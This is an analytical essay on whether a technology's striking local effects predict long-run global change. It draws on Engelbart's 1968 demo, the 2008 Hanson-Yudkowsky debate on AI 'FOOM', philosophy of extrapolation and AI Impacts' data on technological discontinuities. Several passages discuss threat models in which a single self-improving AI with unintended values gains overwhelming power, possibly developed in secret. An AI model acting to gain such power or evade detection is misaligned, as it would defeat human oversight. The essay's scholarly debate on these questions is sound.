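# Whether a technology's local effects predict long-run global change

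## The inference from a striking feature to a changed world

Long-range technology forecasts often start from a new tool or method that makes a large difference where people first use it. The forecaster concludes that it will also make a large difference to the whole economy or the course of history. Sometimes this is right, as with farming, which began with a few people who settled in one place and eventually transformed human life. Far more often, an invention transforms a workshop or laboratory but doesn't change the growth of the world economy. The strength of the local effect is a poor guide to which of these will happen.

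In 1968 Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of human-computer interaction, demonstrated his team's work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It included the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with interactive text, hypertext links, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had laid out a plan six years earlier for his team to use computer tools to build better ones, then use those to build still better ones. The audience could see that the features worked. Suppose one of them had tried that evening to work out from the demonstration what the world would be like in 2018.

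The mouse, email and hypertext spread almost everywhere, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, discussed the case in a 2008 series of blog posts, later published in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He judged that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. He thought a few key insights were not enough because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

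Then there is the economy. Hanson had looked at world output in June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, and found that it grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003. He could attribute no short-term acceleration to any particular technology. So a visitor who left the hall predicting a mouse on every desk would have been right, and if he had gone on to predict faster world growth he would have had nothing in those figures to point to. (Steady growth does not prove that computers added nothing. Growth might have slowed without them.)

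### Five claims in one

The audience saw a locally influential feature, which is a property of a technology that demonstrably causes a large effect in the task, firm or field where people first use it. To infer that the technology will transform the world, a forecaster needs five claims, and people tend to assert them all at once.

1. The feature causes a large effect where people first use it.
2. The same cause will work elsewhere.
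3. The local gains add up to a large gain in the aggregate, meaning a measure of a whole system, such as national output, as against one task.
4. The gain raises the rate of growth and not only the level of output.
5. The change is sudden.

A technology can have a large effect in one place without having the same effect elsewhere. Suppose a workshop spends ten hours of labour on each chair, four of them on gluing and clamping. A new glue that sets almost at once cuts those four hours to one, so a chair takes seven hours and output per worker rises by about 43 percent. But this gain may depend on the workshop's dry air. In a boatyard, the glue might soften and the builders might go back to screws.

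In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson recalled that people in the 1960s thought anything that could play chess had to be smart, so whoever solved chess could solve everything. Engineers eventually built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not do much besides play chess.

If the glue worked in every furniture shop in the country, and furniture were half a percent of national output, a 43 percent gain there would add about a fifth of one percent to the total. That could be smaller than the revisions to the annual figures. Hanson made this point more generally in IEEE Spectrum. A tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually improves the whole only a little.

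If the glue were even better, builders, carmakers and shipyards might all adopt it over ten years, leaving national output 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. An economy that normally grows at 2 percent a year would grow at about 3 percent during that decade, then return to 2 percent once everyone had the glue. Economists call this one-time rise in output a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in how fast output grows. To produce one, the glue would have to do something more, such as letting laboratories build instruments faster, so that they find the next useful material sooner, and the one after that.

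Over fifty years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year multiplies its output by 2.7. With the one-time gain from the glue, the figure is 3.0, and with permanent growth of 3 percent it is 4.4. During the first decade, however, growth is about 3 percent whether the gain is one-time or permanent, so a forecaster cannot tell the two cases apart from the growth figures alone.

A growth effect can also arrive slowly. If the laboratories adopt the glue one by one, growth might rise gradually from 2 to 3 percent over forty years, and no single year would stand out. A discontinuity, by contrast, is a sudden jump in a measured trend. Its size is measured in years of earlier progress. If the best glue had been getting stronger by one unit a year and the new one beats the old record by thirty units, glue strength has a thirty-year discontinuity. That jump need not cause a discontinuity in chair production,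 and it is very unlikely to cause one in national output.

The five claims do not strictly build on one another. A sudden jump can raise the level of output without changing its growth rate. A feature that helps only modestly in each place can have a large total effect if it helps in nearly every place, so a forecaster who sees no striking local effect cannot safely rule out a large global change.

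### Counting past cases

A shortcut is to ask how often similar things have changed the world before. The past cases a forecaster compares with the new one are the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred among them. For a lasting change in world growth, the base rate looks tiny. Hanson described sets of tools that improve one another in a burst, as Engelbart hoped his would, and counted at most three such bursts in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. In IEEE Spectrum, he rated the innovations behind those shifts as far more potent than fire, writing, computers or plastics.

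By that count, any new invention is overwhelmingly unlikely to change world growth, but the count depends on the class of inventions chosen. Almost none of the inventions that impressed experts changed world growth. The class "machines that can do most human mental work" had no earlier cases when Hanson wrote, and so no base rate. Anyone who uses a base rate therefore has to argue for one class over another, and the longest public argument about that choice took place on a blog.

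### The exchange of 2008

Hanson shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In June 2008 Hanson published his forecast of a coming jump in growth, and on 23 June Yudkowsky posted a first reply, which he described as a down payment on a fuller one. The argument resumed in earnest on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to improve a set of tools using those same tools, in secret, until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The next day he offered Engelbart as the nearest real case. Two days later he asked why, if nobody would believe UberTool, anyone should believe the same story about a small team with an AI. Posts followed every few days, and often daily, until mid-December,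 including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

It would be easy to cast Hanson as the man who expected little to happen. He expected an upheaval. In IEEE Spectrum he divided the human past into eras of roughly steady growth. The population doubled about every quarter of a million years while people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. World output now doubles about every fifteen years. Each switch made growth between 60 and 250 times as fast, and if another switch followed the pattern, he wrote, the economy would double every week to month. (Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks, so the published range is faster than his own factors imply.)

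He thought the most likely trigger was a machine that could replace human labour in all kinds of work, since about two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages. His best guess was that this machine would be a software copy of a scanned human brain. In this picture, many developers sell to and copy one another, no single team or machine gets far ahead, and the growth spreads through the whole world economy.

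Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to change the world. An AI that could redesign its own software might use each improvement to find the next, and beyond some threshold its abilities would climb very steeply, an event he called a hard takeoff, or "FOOM". He credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario he doubted, in which a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in the software's architecture. Yudkowsky's argument would work equally well if the takeoff lasted one week or two years. He cared whether it would happen because he thought that builders with a shallow understanding of their system would, by default, end up with an immensely capable machine whose values were not the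 ones they wanted.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. In a post of 18 November, Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on, including that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability at less than 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 percent.

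Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that capable machines would raise the growth rate of output, not only its level. They disagreed about how a local advance becomes a global one. In Hanson's account, an advance has to spread through sales, copying and many complementary improvements by other people. In Yudkowsky's, a single system builds on its own advance until the place where it started makes up most of the world, so the questions of whether a cause works elsewhere and whether the gains add up hardly arise.

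The speed also had practical consequences. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique, quotes Hanson as expecting the next transition to last roughly a decade, which he thought would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to reveal a system with the wrong aims. A two-year transition, carried out secretly in one place, would leave less opportunity for this. When Hanson objected in 2008 that the world might notice such a project after a year and destroy it, Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

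They argued it again in person in June 2011, at the offices of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson recorded the motion in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011): the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion, which led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. The swing is weak evidence about AI, because twenty fewer people took sides in the second vote and Hanson remarked that contrarians usually "win" such debates. The discussion site LessWrong lists one more post by Hanson, from 2014, in its guide to the dispute.

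By then Hanson and Yudkowsky had long been arguing about more than AI. Yudkowsky recalled a conversation at a conference in Oxford, before the main exchange, in which Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, because it had never occurred to him that his view ought to yield numbers. Throughout the debate, Hanson wanted to reason with concepts that economists had already tested on many other cases, while Yudkowsky wanted to reason from what a self-improving system would do. Yudkowsky thought old patterns were a bad guide once their causes had changed.

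Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson claimed much precision. Yudkowsky said that progress should speed up but would not say by how much. When he asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth eras failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. That is a lot of doubt for a forecast that includes a doubling time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* grants that there is a trend but asks what rule of inference justifies extending it.

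Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on a reference class. Hanson put AI alongside farming and industry because each had brought a sudden speed-up in growth. Yudkowsky said on the first day of the November exchange that farming set too low a standard. He compared AI to the first molecule that copied itself and the arrival of human intelligence, since each, in his view, had changed the process that does the improving. In December Hanson asked, "But why should we accept this reference?" The same question could be asked about his own list. Both lists consist of real events, so a forecaster cannot choose between them by counting cases. The forecaster has to know what caused the earlier changes and whether the same causes are at work in the new case.

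## When a cause found in one setting will work in another

A forecaster has to say what the cause was before asking whether it will work in a new setting, and the record usually fits several answers. If every glued joint in a chair workshop has held, but all of them set in dry air, the record fits both "this glue holds" and "this glue holds in dry air". Nobody will learn which is right until someone uses the glue in damp conditions, such as on a boat.

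The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how general the problem is by inventing the word "grue." A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say the first day of 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that the first emerald dug up in 2040 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before 2040 doesn't help, because each green one supports both claims equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents this as the problem of distinguishing projectible predicates, the descriptions that people may carry over to new cases, from other predicates.

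Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, which favors terms that people have often used in past predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and have never used "grue", which gives some reason to predict that emeralds will stay green. Entrenchment helps less in forecasting the effects of a new machine, because the descriptions a forecaster needs, such as "computing power" or "intelligence", have short histories as predictors of anything.

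### Water, rice and combine harvesters

When two descriptions fit the same past, the difference between them can matter a great deal to the people affected. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, Trott relays the anthropologist James Scott's account of a government irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The water let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone did better, from the large landowners to the poorest villagers, who lived on wages from field work. But farmers now had to clear the first crop quickly to plant the second, and the landowners soon found that renting combine harvesters worked better than hiring people. The labourers' wages suffered, as did the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that wealthy farmers had used to keep workers loyal.

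An observer in the early seasons could have written either "irrigation raises labourers' incomes" or "irrigation raises labourers' incomes while people cut the rice by hand". Both were true of every season he had seen. The longer description was the better basis for prediction, and the condition it adds is an ordinary one, unlike the contrived predicate "grue".

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has studied this problem in medicine and public policy for years. Cartwright (2011) distinguishes the claim that a treatment works somewhere from the claim that "it will work for us". A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, is ideal for showing that the treatment caused the outcome in some of the people in the study. But she argues that it is no better a basis for predicting results elsewhere than knowing that the treatment worked for any other people in any other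 circumstances. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright criticised a movement in development economics that wanted to base predictions about development on such trials.

Her reason is that a cause produces its effect only in combination with other factors. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) describes how Cartwright and her co-author Hardie borrow J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In the rice example, water alone could not raise a labourer's income (insufficient). It did so together with landowners who needed many workers at harvest and had no cheaper way to cut the crop, and in that combination the extra income depended on the water (necessary). The whole combination was enough to raise the labourer's income (sufficient), though a new factory nearby might have raised wages too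 (unnecessary).

Cartwright calls the other members of the team support factors. Cartwright (2013) asks for evidence of two things before a result "there" is counted as evidence about "here". The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some individuals here must have a complete set of the support factors. A second Malaysian village might fail on either count. Its villagers might fish for a living, so water for rice would not help them, or they might grow rice and already own combines.

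The village in Scott's account had the support factors at first, but the irrigation removed one of them. It made a fast harvest valuable, which gave landowners a reason to stop relying on harvest workers. Even for the same village, a forecast a few years ahead would have been for a different setting. Technologies with large effects are especially likely to change their setting in this way, because large effects give people reasons to change how they do things.

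### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose an official wants to know whether irrigation will help labourers in another district. To be certain, he would need to know how landowners there respond to a second crop. The direct way to find out is to dig the canal, but then he no longer needs the forecast. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they can't study the new setting properly, yet to show that the extrapolation is sound, they seem to need the knowledge they lack.

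One approach is to assume that a result carries over unless there is some reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott points out that, oddly, ignorance makes such a forecast easier to justify, because someone who knows less about two places can name fewer differences between them. Much of the enthusiasm for new technology seems to rest on this kind of reasoning.

Steel's preferred remedy is comparative process tracing, which breaks the causal chain into stages and compares the two cases at the stages where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People exposed to it had higher rates of cancer, but that was only a correlation, and a trial would have been unethical. To find out whether people were more like rats or mice, researchers compared how the three species process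 the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, while rats and people were not. Rats were therefore the better guide to its effects on people, and the researchers could conclude this without tracing the whole chain in humans.

The official can do the same without knowing everything about the other district. He can ask how its farmers would harvest the first crop before the second planting, and what it costs there to rent a combine or hire a field labourer for a day. He can learn all of that without digging. But he first has to think of combines himself, because the method doesn't identify them.

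Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, adds that a forecaster must know much more to predict the size of a policy's effect in a new place than to predict that it will have some effect. In his example, access to small loans raises a household's welfare by letting it invest in durable goods, and older people invest more. If the new population is younger, an analyst can reweight the measured effect by age, but only by assuming that loans lead to investment, and investment to welfare, in the same mathematical form in both places. Checking those assumptions may take so much evidence about the new population that the original study no longer adds anything, a problem Khosrowi calls the extrapolator's bind. Cartwright and Steel mostly aim to show only that there will be some effect. Someone who predicts a changed world economy needs the size of the effect in many places, at a future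 date for which nobody can yet collect evidence, whereas people had already been eating aflatoxin for a long time.

### "Test Near, Apply Far"

Hanson's answer to this predicament was a rule that concepts should be tested on nearby cases before being applied to distant ones. He set it out on 3 December 2008, in the third week of his main exchange with Yudkowsky, in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast distant topics. He told them yes, but said that if they doubted the markets, they should test them instead on many similar forecasts that come due quickly, with rival methods forecasting the same things. By the same rule, someone who explains the vast voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should ask where nearby one might find or make some.

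His reason was that concepts are too easy to invent. There are endless ways to divide up the world, and most add no insight beyond what other ways give. People know enough about familiar subjects to tell good concepts from bad ones, but they don't know enough about the far future. He therefore thought they should apply to the far future only concepts that have already worked on familiar subjects.

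An abstraction here is a general concept or model that leaves out detail so that people can apply it to other cases. It is vetted if people looking for its faults have already tried it on many known cases. This resembles Goodman's entrenchment, which "green" has because people have used it a lot. Hanson's standard is stricter, since he wanted concepts that had faced tests they could have failed.

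Hanson's complaint was aimed at Yudkowsky, who on 21 November had gone through the history of life using concepts of his own: how many good improvements lie close to where a search has got to, how many resources the search has, and how efficiently it uses them. Yudkowsky guessed that in small populations the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of population size, but said that he was only eyeballing it and that a laboratory could check. He called it "a matter of taste" whether the first cells had changed how evolution works or only opened up new things for it to find, and when he got to DNA he remarked that the abstractions were already breaking down, which strongly supported Hanson's complaint.

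Yudkowsky did test his claims against nearby cases when he could. To argue that AI systems would not trade improvements with one another, he pointed out that in 2008 someone writing a new AI program might get data from outside but never knowledge that another program had already learned. That was true, and anyone could check it, but it no longer holds in the form he gave it because many developers now start from a model that someone else has trained. A generalisation can pass every nearby test and still depend on temporary conditions that nobody noticed.

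### What Moore's law is a law of

Yudkowsky replied the next day with "Underconstrained Abstractions". He agreed that checking concepts against history was a good trick, but said it was one of many, because history often "verifies" several concepts at once. This problem gets worse the further a subject is from regular things like atoms, and the more moving parts lie behind what people observe.

Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals (he used eighteen months). It is usually graphed against the year, but Yudkowsky asked whether time is the right variable. Computing power could instead depend on investment in factories and research, which might have been growing even faster than computing power, so that each doubling cost more than the last. Or it could depend on the work of human researchers, who think at a certain rate. Over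 the fifty years before 2008, time passed, investment grew and researchers kept working, so the historical curve is consistent with all three explanations.

They come apart once computers do the research. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but some invented ones show how far apart they get.

If time drives computing power, computing power will keep doubling every eighteen months no matter who does the research. Eight doublings, a 256-fold rise, will take twelve years.

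If investment drives it, suppose that each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before, and that spending has quadrupled every eighteen months to pay for it. When computers do the research, each doubling of computing power also halves the price of research. Spending then has to double, rather than quadruple, to buy the next step. If spending keeps growing at its old rate, the doubling time settles at nine months, and eight doublings take about six years. If spending stops growing, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. (Even this flatters the computers, because some of the money builds factories, and a cheaper researcher doesn't make a factory cheaper.)

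If researchers' thinking drives the doubling of chip speed, each doubling takes eighteen months of thought as the researchers experience it. If the researchers themselves run on the newest chips, the first doubling takes eighteen calendar months, the second nine, and the third four and a half. Eight doublings would take just under three years, and so would eight hundred, so something other than thought, such as building and testing the chips, would probably become the limit well before the eight hundredth.

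So the same fifty years of data are compatible with twelve years, six years or three. Yudkowsky thought it silly to suppose that progress would have kept to the same timetable if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips. He was surely right, since time alone doesn't produce new designs. But that leaves both investment and thinking speed as possible causes. No researcher in those fifty years thought at twice the normal rate, so the record can't show how much progress would speed up if researchers thought faster.

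A forecaster who has picked the right concept still has to decide how to apply it. Yudkowsky's example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in his 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated the computing power of the human brain and used Moore's law to work out when computers would match it. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's calculations implied that AI should have arrived by about 2008. The supercomputers of 2008 were more powerful than Moravec had predicted, but AI had not arrived. He went wrong on whether an AI would need as much computing power as a brain and whether it would appear as soon as one supercomputer had that much, questions he had discussed much less than the brain estimate.

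Hanson had similar doubts about hardware. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that researchers still couldn't reproduce all the small, messy things that insects do, although they had computing power on the scale of an insect's. Yudkowsky repeated his objection in a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021), this time against a newer forecast that took its scale from human biology. He said that people know how many watts a brain and an AI system each use, and that the two figures are so far apart that neither would have helped anyone guess the other. He asked why anyone should expect better from comparing computations, which people know less about.

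### Who decides that a model counts as vetted

The discussion under "Underconstrained Abstractions" turned to who had the right to call a concept tested. Yudkowsky had criticized a model from growth economics in which new ideas come from combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas give 161,700 possible trios, so people will never run out. He said the model used only the claim that there are more ideas than people to work on them, and that any other theory of ideas with that feature would fit the data as well. The arithmetic about trios had therefore not been tested.

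Hundreds of researchers had worked full-time for decades on growth theory and research policy, testing models against one another and against data. Hanson asked whether he should conclude that their whole field was useless as a source of concepts, or that Yudkowsky's concepts were just as good. Yudkowsky was asking people to believe his new concepts, arguing that the topic was too unfamiliar for the old ones to work. Hanson replied that unvetted abstractions "cannot be trusted just because it would be convenient to trust them".

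Yudkowsky then asked him to apply the vetted concepts to a hypothetical case in which, starting in 1970, a computer could run the equivalent of a human researcher in real time. He asked whether Moore's law would have gone differently from then on, and which of those concepts supported the answer.

Hanson offered his unpublished 1998 paper, which added machine workers to one of the simplest standard growth models. He called it early and crude. Yudkowsky read it and reported that it left out minds faster than human ones. In it, machine labour only got cheaper over time. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take on before it no longer counted as vetted, and whether a model with fewer changes and a more dramatic result would be considered equally good.

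The question was fair, and Hanson didn't give a number. In the same discussion, he said that vetting comes in degrees and that he had no rule against using unvetted ideas. He thought confidence in an idea should depend on how well it has been tested and how far its use is from the setting where it was tested. He also defended his paper's treatment of labour, saying that economists like their simplest models to have a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think.

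Yudkowsky answered that having a hundred times as many researchers is not the same as giving researchers a hundred times as long, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. Someone with computers a hundred times faster can choose more researchers, more time for each, or a mixture, depending on what gets results soonest. He argued that the benefit must therefore be at least as great as that of speeding up time a hundredfold. Hanson accepted that the research sector could reasonably have its own formula for how workers' speed counts.

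Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point. Economists had tested their single quantity of labour on people, who all think at roughly the same speed. Those tests had never covered the coming change in thinking speed, and counting researchers and decades wouldn't reveal that gap. This didn't support his own model, which nobody had tested on fast researchers either. Hanson's rule still supports lower confidence in both models.

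### The rise of humans

Yudkowsky had already asked Hanson how he would have handled a harder case, the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that someone could have tested before it happened.

The evolution of the human brain is the best example of a small local change with global effects. By Yudkowsky's figures, a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and most of the architecture seems to be the same. Hanson answered that it was very hard to say what evidence an observer at the time would have had. He conceded that some possible observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job".

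So someone who followed Hanson's rule might have missed the most important event in the history of life on Earth since the evolution of sex. That is a serious failure, but such upheavals are rare, and the rule also prevents a great many false alarms. An observer who relaxed it and looked for large brains would have bet on elephants and whales, whose brains are larger than a human's. One who looked for large societies might have picked ants.

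Yudkowsky also used the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence about AI. He argued that improvements to the brain had not become rapidly harder for natural selection to produce. The human brain is not a thousand times larger than the chimpanzee's, and although genes related to the brain were under stronger selection in the human line, he thought it was not a thousand times stronger. If improvements had rapidly become harder, so great a gain in ability should have required a much larger brain or much stronger selection. Hanson replied that a factor of four was "far from sufficient" to show that they had not, and that Yudkowsky should publish if he had a real result.

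How much we can infer from the factor of four depends on how much of the gain in ability came from the brain. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo said he had found it fairly compelling that AIs would shoot ahead as humans had shot ahead of other animals, until he looked at the details. He said part of the human jump came from a sharp cultural shift, when people began to learn from one another and build on what they had learned, and that training an AI would involve no similar shift. A better brain in an animal with nobody to learn from might have changed very little. In Cartwright's terms, culture was a support factor, and people who reason from brain size alone leave it out.

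Hanson later told AI Impacts that the literature on what makes humans unique traces language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in architecture. Proof of an important architectural difference between the brains of humans and other primates would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view, as an example of one big innovation transforming a whole system.

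Yudkowsky accepted the point about culture but denied that it helped. He said AIs would lack some things that humans had but would have others. Human brains can't be joined to make a larger one, but he thought it far more plausible that someone could run more and more of an AI. Ngo replied that the neural networks of the time could not easily use more computing power after training. (Developers have since built models that do better when they spend longer on a question.) Yudkowsky then argued more broadly that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people expect AI's development to be smooth only because they don't yet know how it will go. He thought the right lesson from culture was to "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up".

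Ngo had a general reason to expect fewer of them. He thought people would do whatever AI couldn't yet do, which would smooth out its effects. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn culture from, and he suggested that they would have developed more gradually if they had. Yudkowsky said that something like this was part of why he expected little effect on national output until an AI was powerful enough to bypass human economies entirely.

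Ngo's argument is more useful to a forecaster than the appeal to "some weird threshold". It is close to Steel's method because it identifies a stage where early humans and AI differ and the direction of that difference's effect. Someone can also check how far people fill the gaps. The threshold argument may well be right, but it could apply to any ability in any decade.

### Confidence about distant things

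In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson wrote that he thought educated people trust their abstractions too much because using them fluently wins much more status than noticing when they fail. Academics, he said, at least challenge one another's concepts. New concepts spread with less testing in informal intellectual circles, including the "rationalists" whose company he enjoyed, and he called this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggested vetting a concept by finding examples and seeing whether the claim applies to them. He also suggested working a problem with both concepts when one includes the other, then comparing the results, and checking concepts against each other when they cover the same ground.

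A reader objected that respected communities can be wrong for centuries, as learned men were about most of medicine before the twentieth century and most of physics before the seventeenth. This counts against Hanson's argument from the number of people working on growth theory, because people can spend decades refining a concept without ever testing it in a way that could prove it wrong.

Hanson also had a psychological reason for distrusting forecasts about distant things. Construal-level theory proposes that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or are distant in time, space or social connection. In a post of 26 November 2008, reproduced in Panickssery's *Our Thinking*, Hanson applied the theory to futurism after reading about it in *Science*. He expected people to be too confident about the distant future, rely too much on trends and theories, neglect detail, and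 see history as moving towards some great conflict. He added that a bias towards seeing things a certain way doesn't mean they aren't that way.

By 2019 Hanson was applying this to surveys of AI researchers. He recalled that the researchers gave times about twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs as when asked when computers would be able to do almost everything. If computers can do everything more cheaply, the two dates ought to be close. Hanson took the gap as a sign that the answers came from loose, abstract thinking and shouldn't be relied on much. The gap is evidence of that whether or not the psychological theory is right.

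*Predicting the near and distant future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) provides the direct evidence for the claim about confidence, in four studies. In one, people were more confident that psychology experiments would turn out as theory predicted if the experiments were further in the future. In the other three, people predicted their own test scores. For distant tests, they ignored whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended and relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject. The extra confidence appeared when the prediction followed from abstract information, which is how most long-range forecasts are made.

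The theory behind these results is in doubt. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested its basic claim on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose whether to describe actions by their purpose or by their concrete steps, such as describing studying as doing well in school or as reading a textbook. In the original experiment on time, thinking about the more distant future shifted people towards purposes by 0.92 standard deviations, but in the replication the shift was 0.08. For distance in space, it fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and for unlikely events the replication found a shift of 0.03. Social distance shifted people towards concrete steps, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for how pleasant the descriptions were.

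*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes the replication's result to inattentive participants, non-native speakers of the study's language, poor translations and confusing instructions. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both find an effect of time. The effect may be real, but if ordinary inattention across dozens of laboratories can hide it, it must be a good deal smaller or more delicate than the original experiments suggested. Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly, so the finding about confidence still rests on its four original studies, though the explanation for it now has weaker support.

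Hanson's rule doesn't depend on any of this, because forecasts about distant things get little correction however the forecaster thinks. But it is awkward that he relied on the theory. Psychologists had published hundreds of experiments on it, and a large 2015 survey of them found a solid, medium-sized effect. Measured by the number of papers and people, it was about as vetted as an abstraction gets, although independent attempts to repeat the experiments were rare and had given mixed results. *Vet Abstractions* also uses the theory in its opening paragraph to explain how people think.

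## How often technologies jump, and what the jumps changed

Records of past technologies allow the sort of nearby test Hanson asked for, at least on whether change tends to come suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest such test. To estimate how likely AI was to leap ahead of its trend, the group looked for leaps in ships, bridges, guns, cables and other technologies that people have long been improving.

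AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, readers offered a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, rather than choosing technologies at random, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. For each technology it investigated, it looked for a measure with usable historical data. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, that could be the pounds of cotton a worker cleans in a day or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton. When it had a choice, it favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump.

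A sample chosen this way will show jumps more often than technology in general, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives its frequencies only as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. The bound is loose because AI Impacts followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend. Of the 38 trends studied, 32 percent contained at least one such event. (The post's opening gives the number of trends as 37, but its summary and the project's main page give 38, which fits the percentages.)

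| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Four taller pyramids in about a century, then no new record for nearly 4,000 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Years of losses, and no larger ship for about forty years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Failure within weeks |
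| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A permanent link |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Little military success |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Faster aircraft, with a further jump by 1938 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | The world's busiest bridge for motor vehicles |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | No clear early gain in power per dollar |
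| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Much faster progress |

Another five events each jumped ahead by between ten and a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists them as the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets launched into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. A further 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the group's best guess at the trend, but the records were so short, sparse or noisy that Grace did not find them remarkable. She called a jump "robust" only if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. She judged this by eye, and expected a more careful study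 to add or remove no more than three events in the list of ten large ones.

Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps a jump of 10 to 25 years in pounds cleaned per worker, but the data are very doubtful, and American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it. Penicillin produced no jump in American syphilis cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely, and the drug it replaced worked about as well, though it was far more unpleasant to take. Neither of the study's two AI measures, chess ratings and errors in labelling images, had a jump of ten years.

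### What a year of progress is worth

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, as in the glue example, then subtracts the years since the last record. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

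Many trends grow by a percentage and not by a fixed amount. If a measure has been growing at a rate *g*, the number of years that a jump is worth is

ln(new value ÷ old value) ÷ ln(1 + *g*),

minus the years since the last record. Take a machine that beats last week's record tenfold. On a trend that grows 2 percent a year, that is worth about 116 years. On a trend that grows 40 percent a year, it is worth about 7, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity at all.

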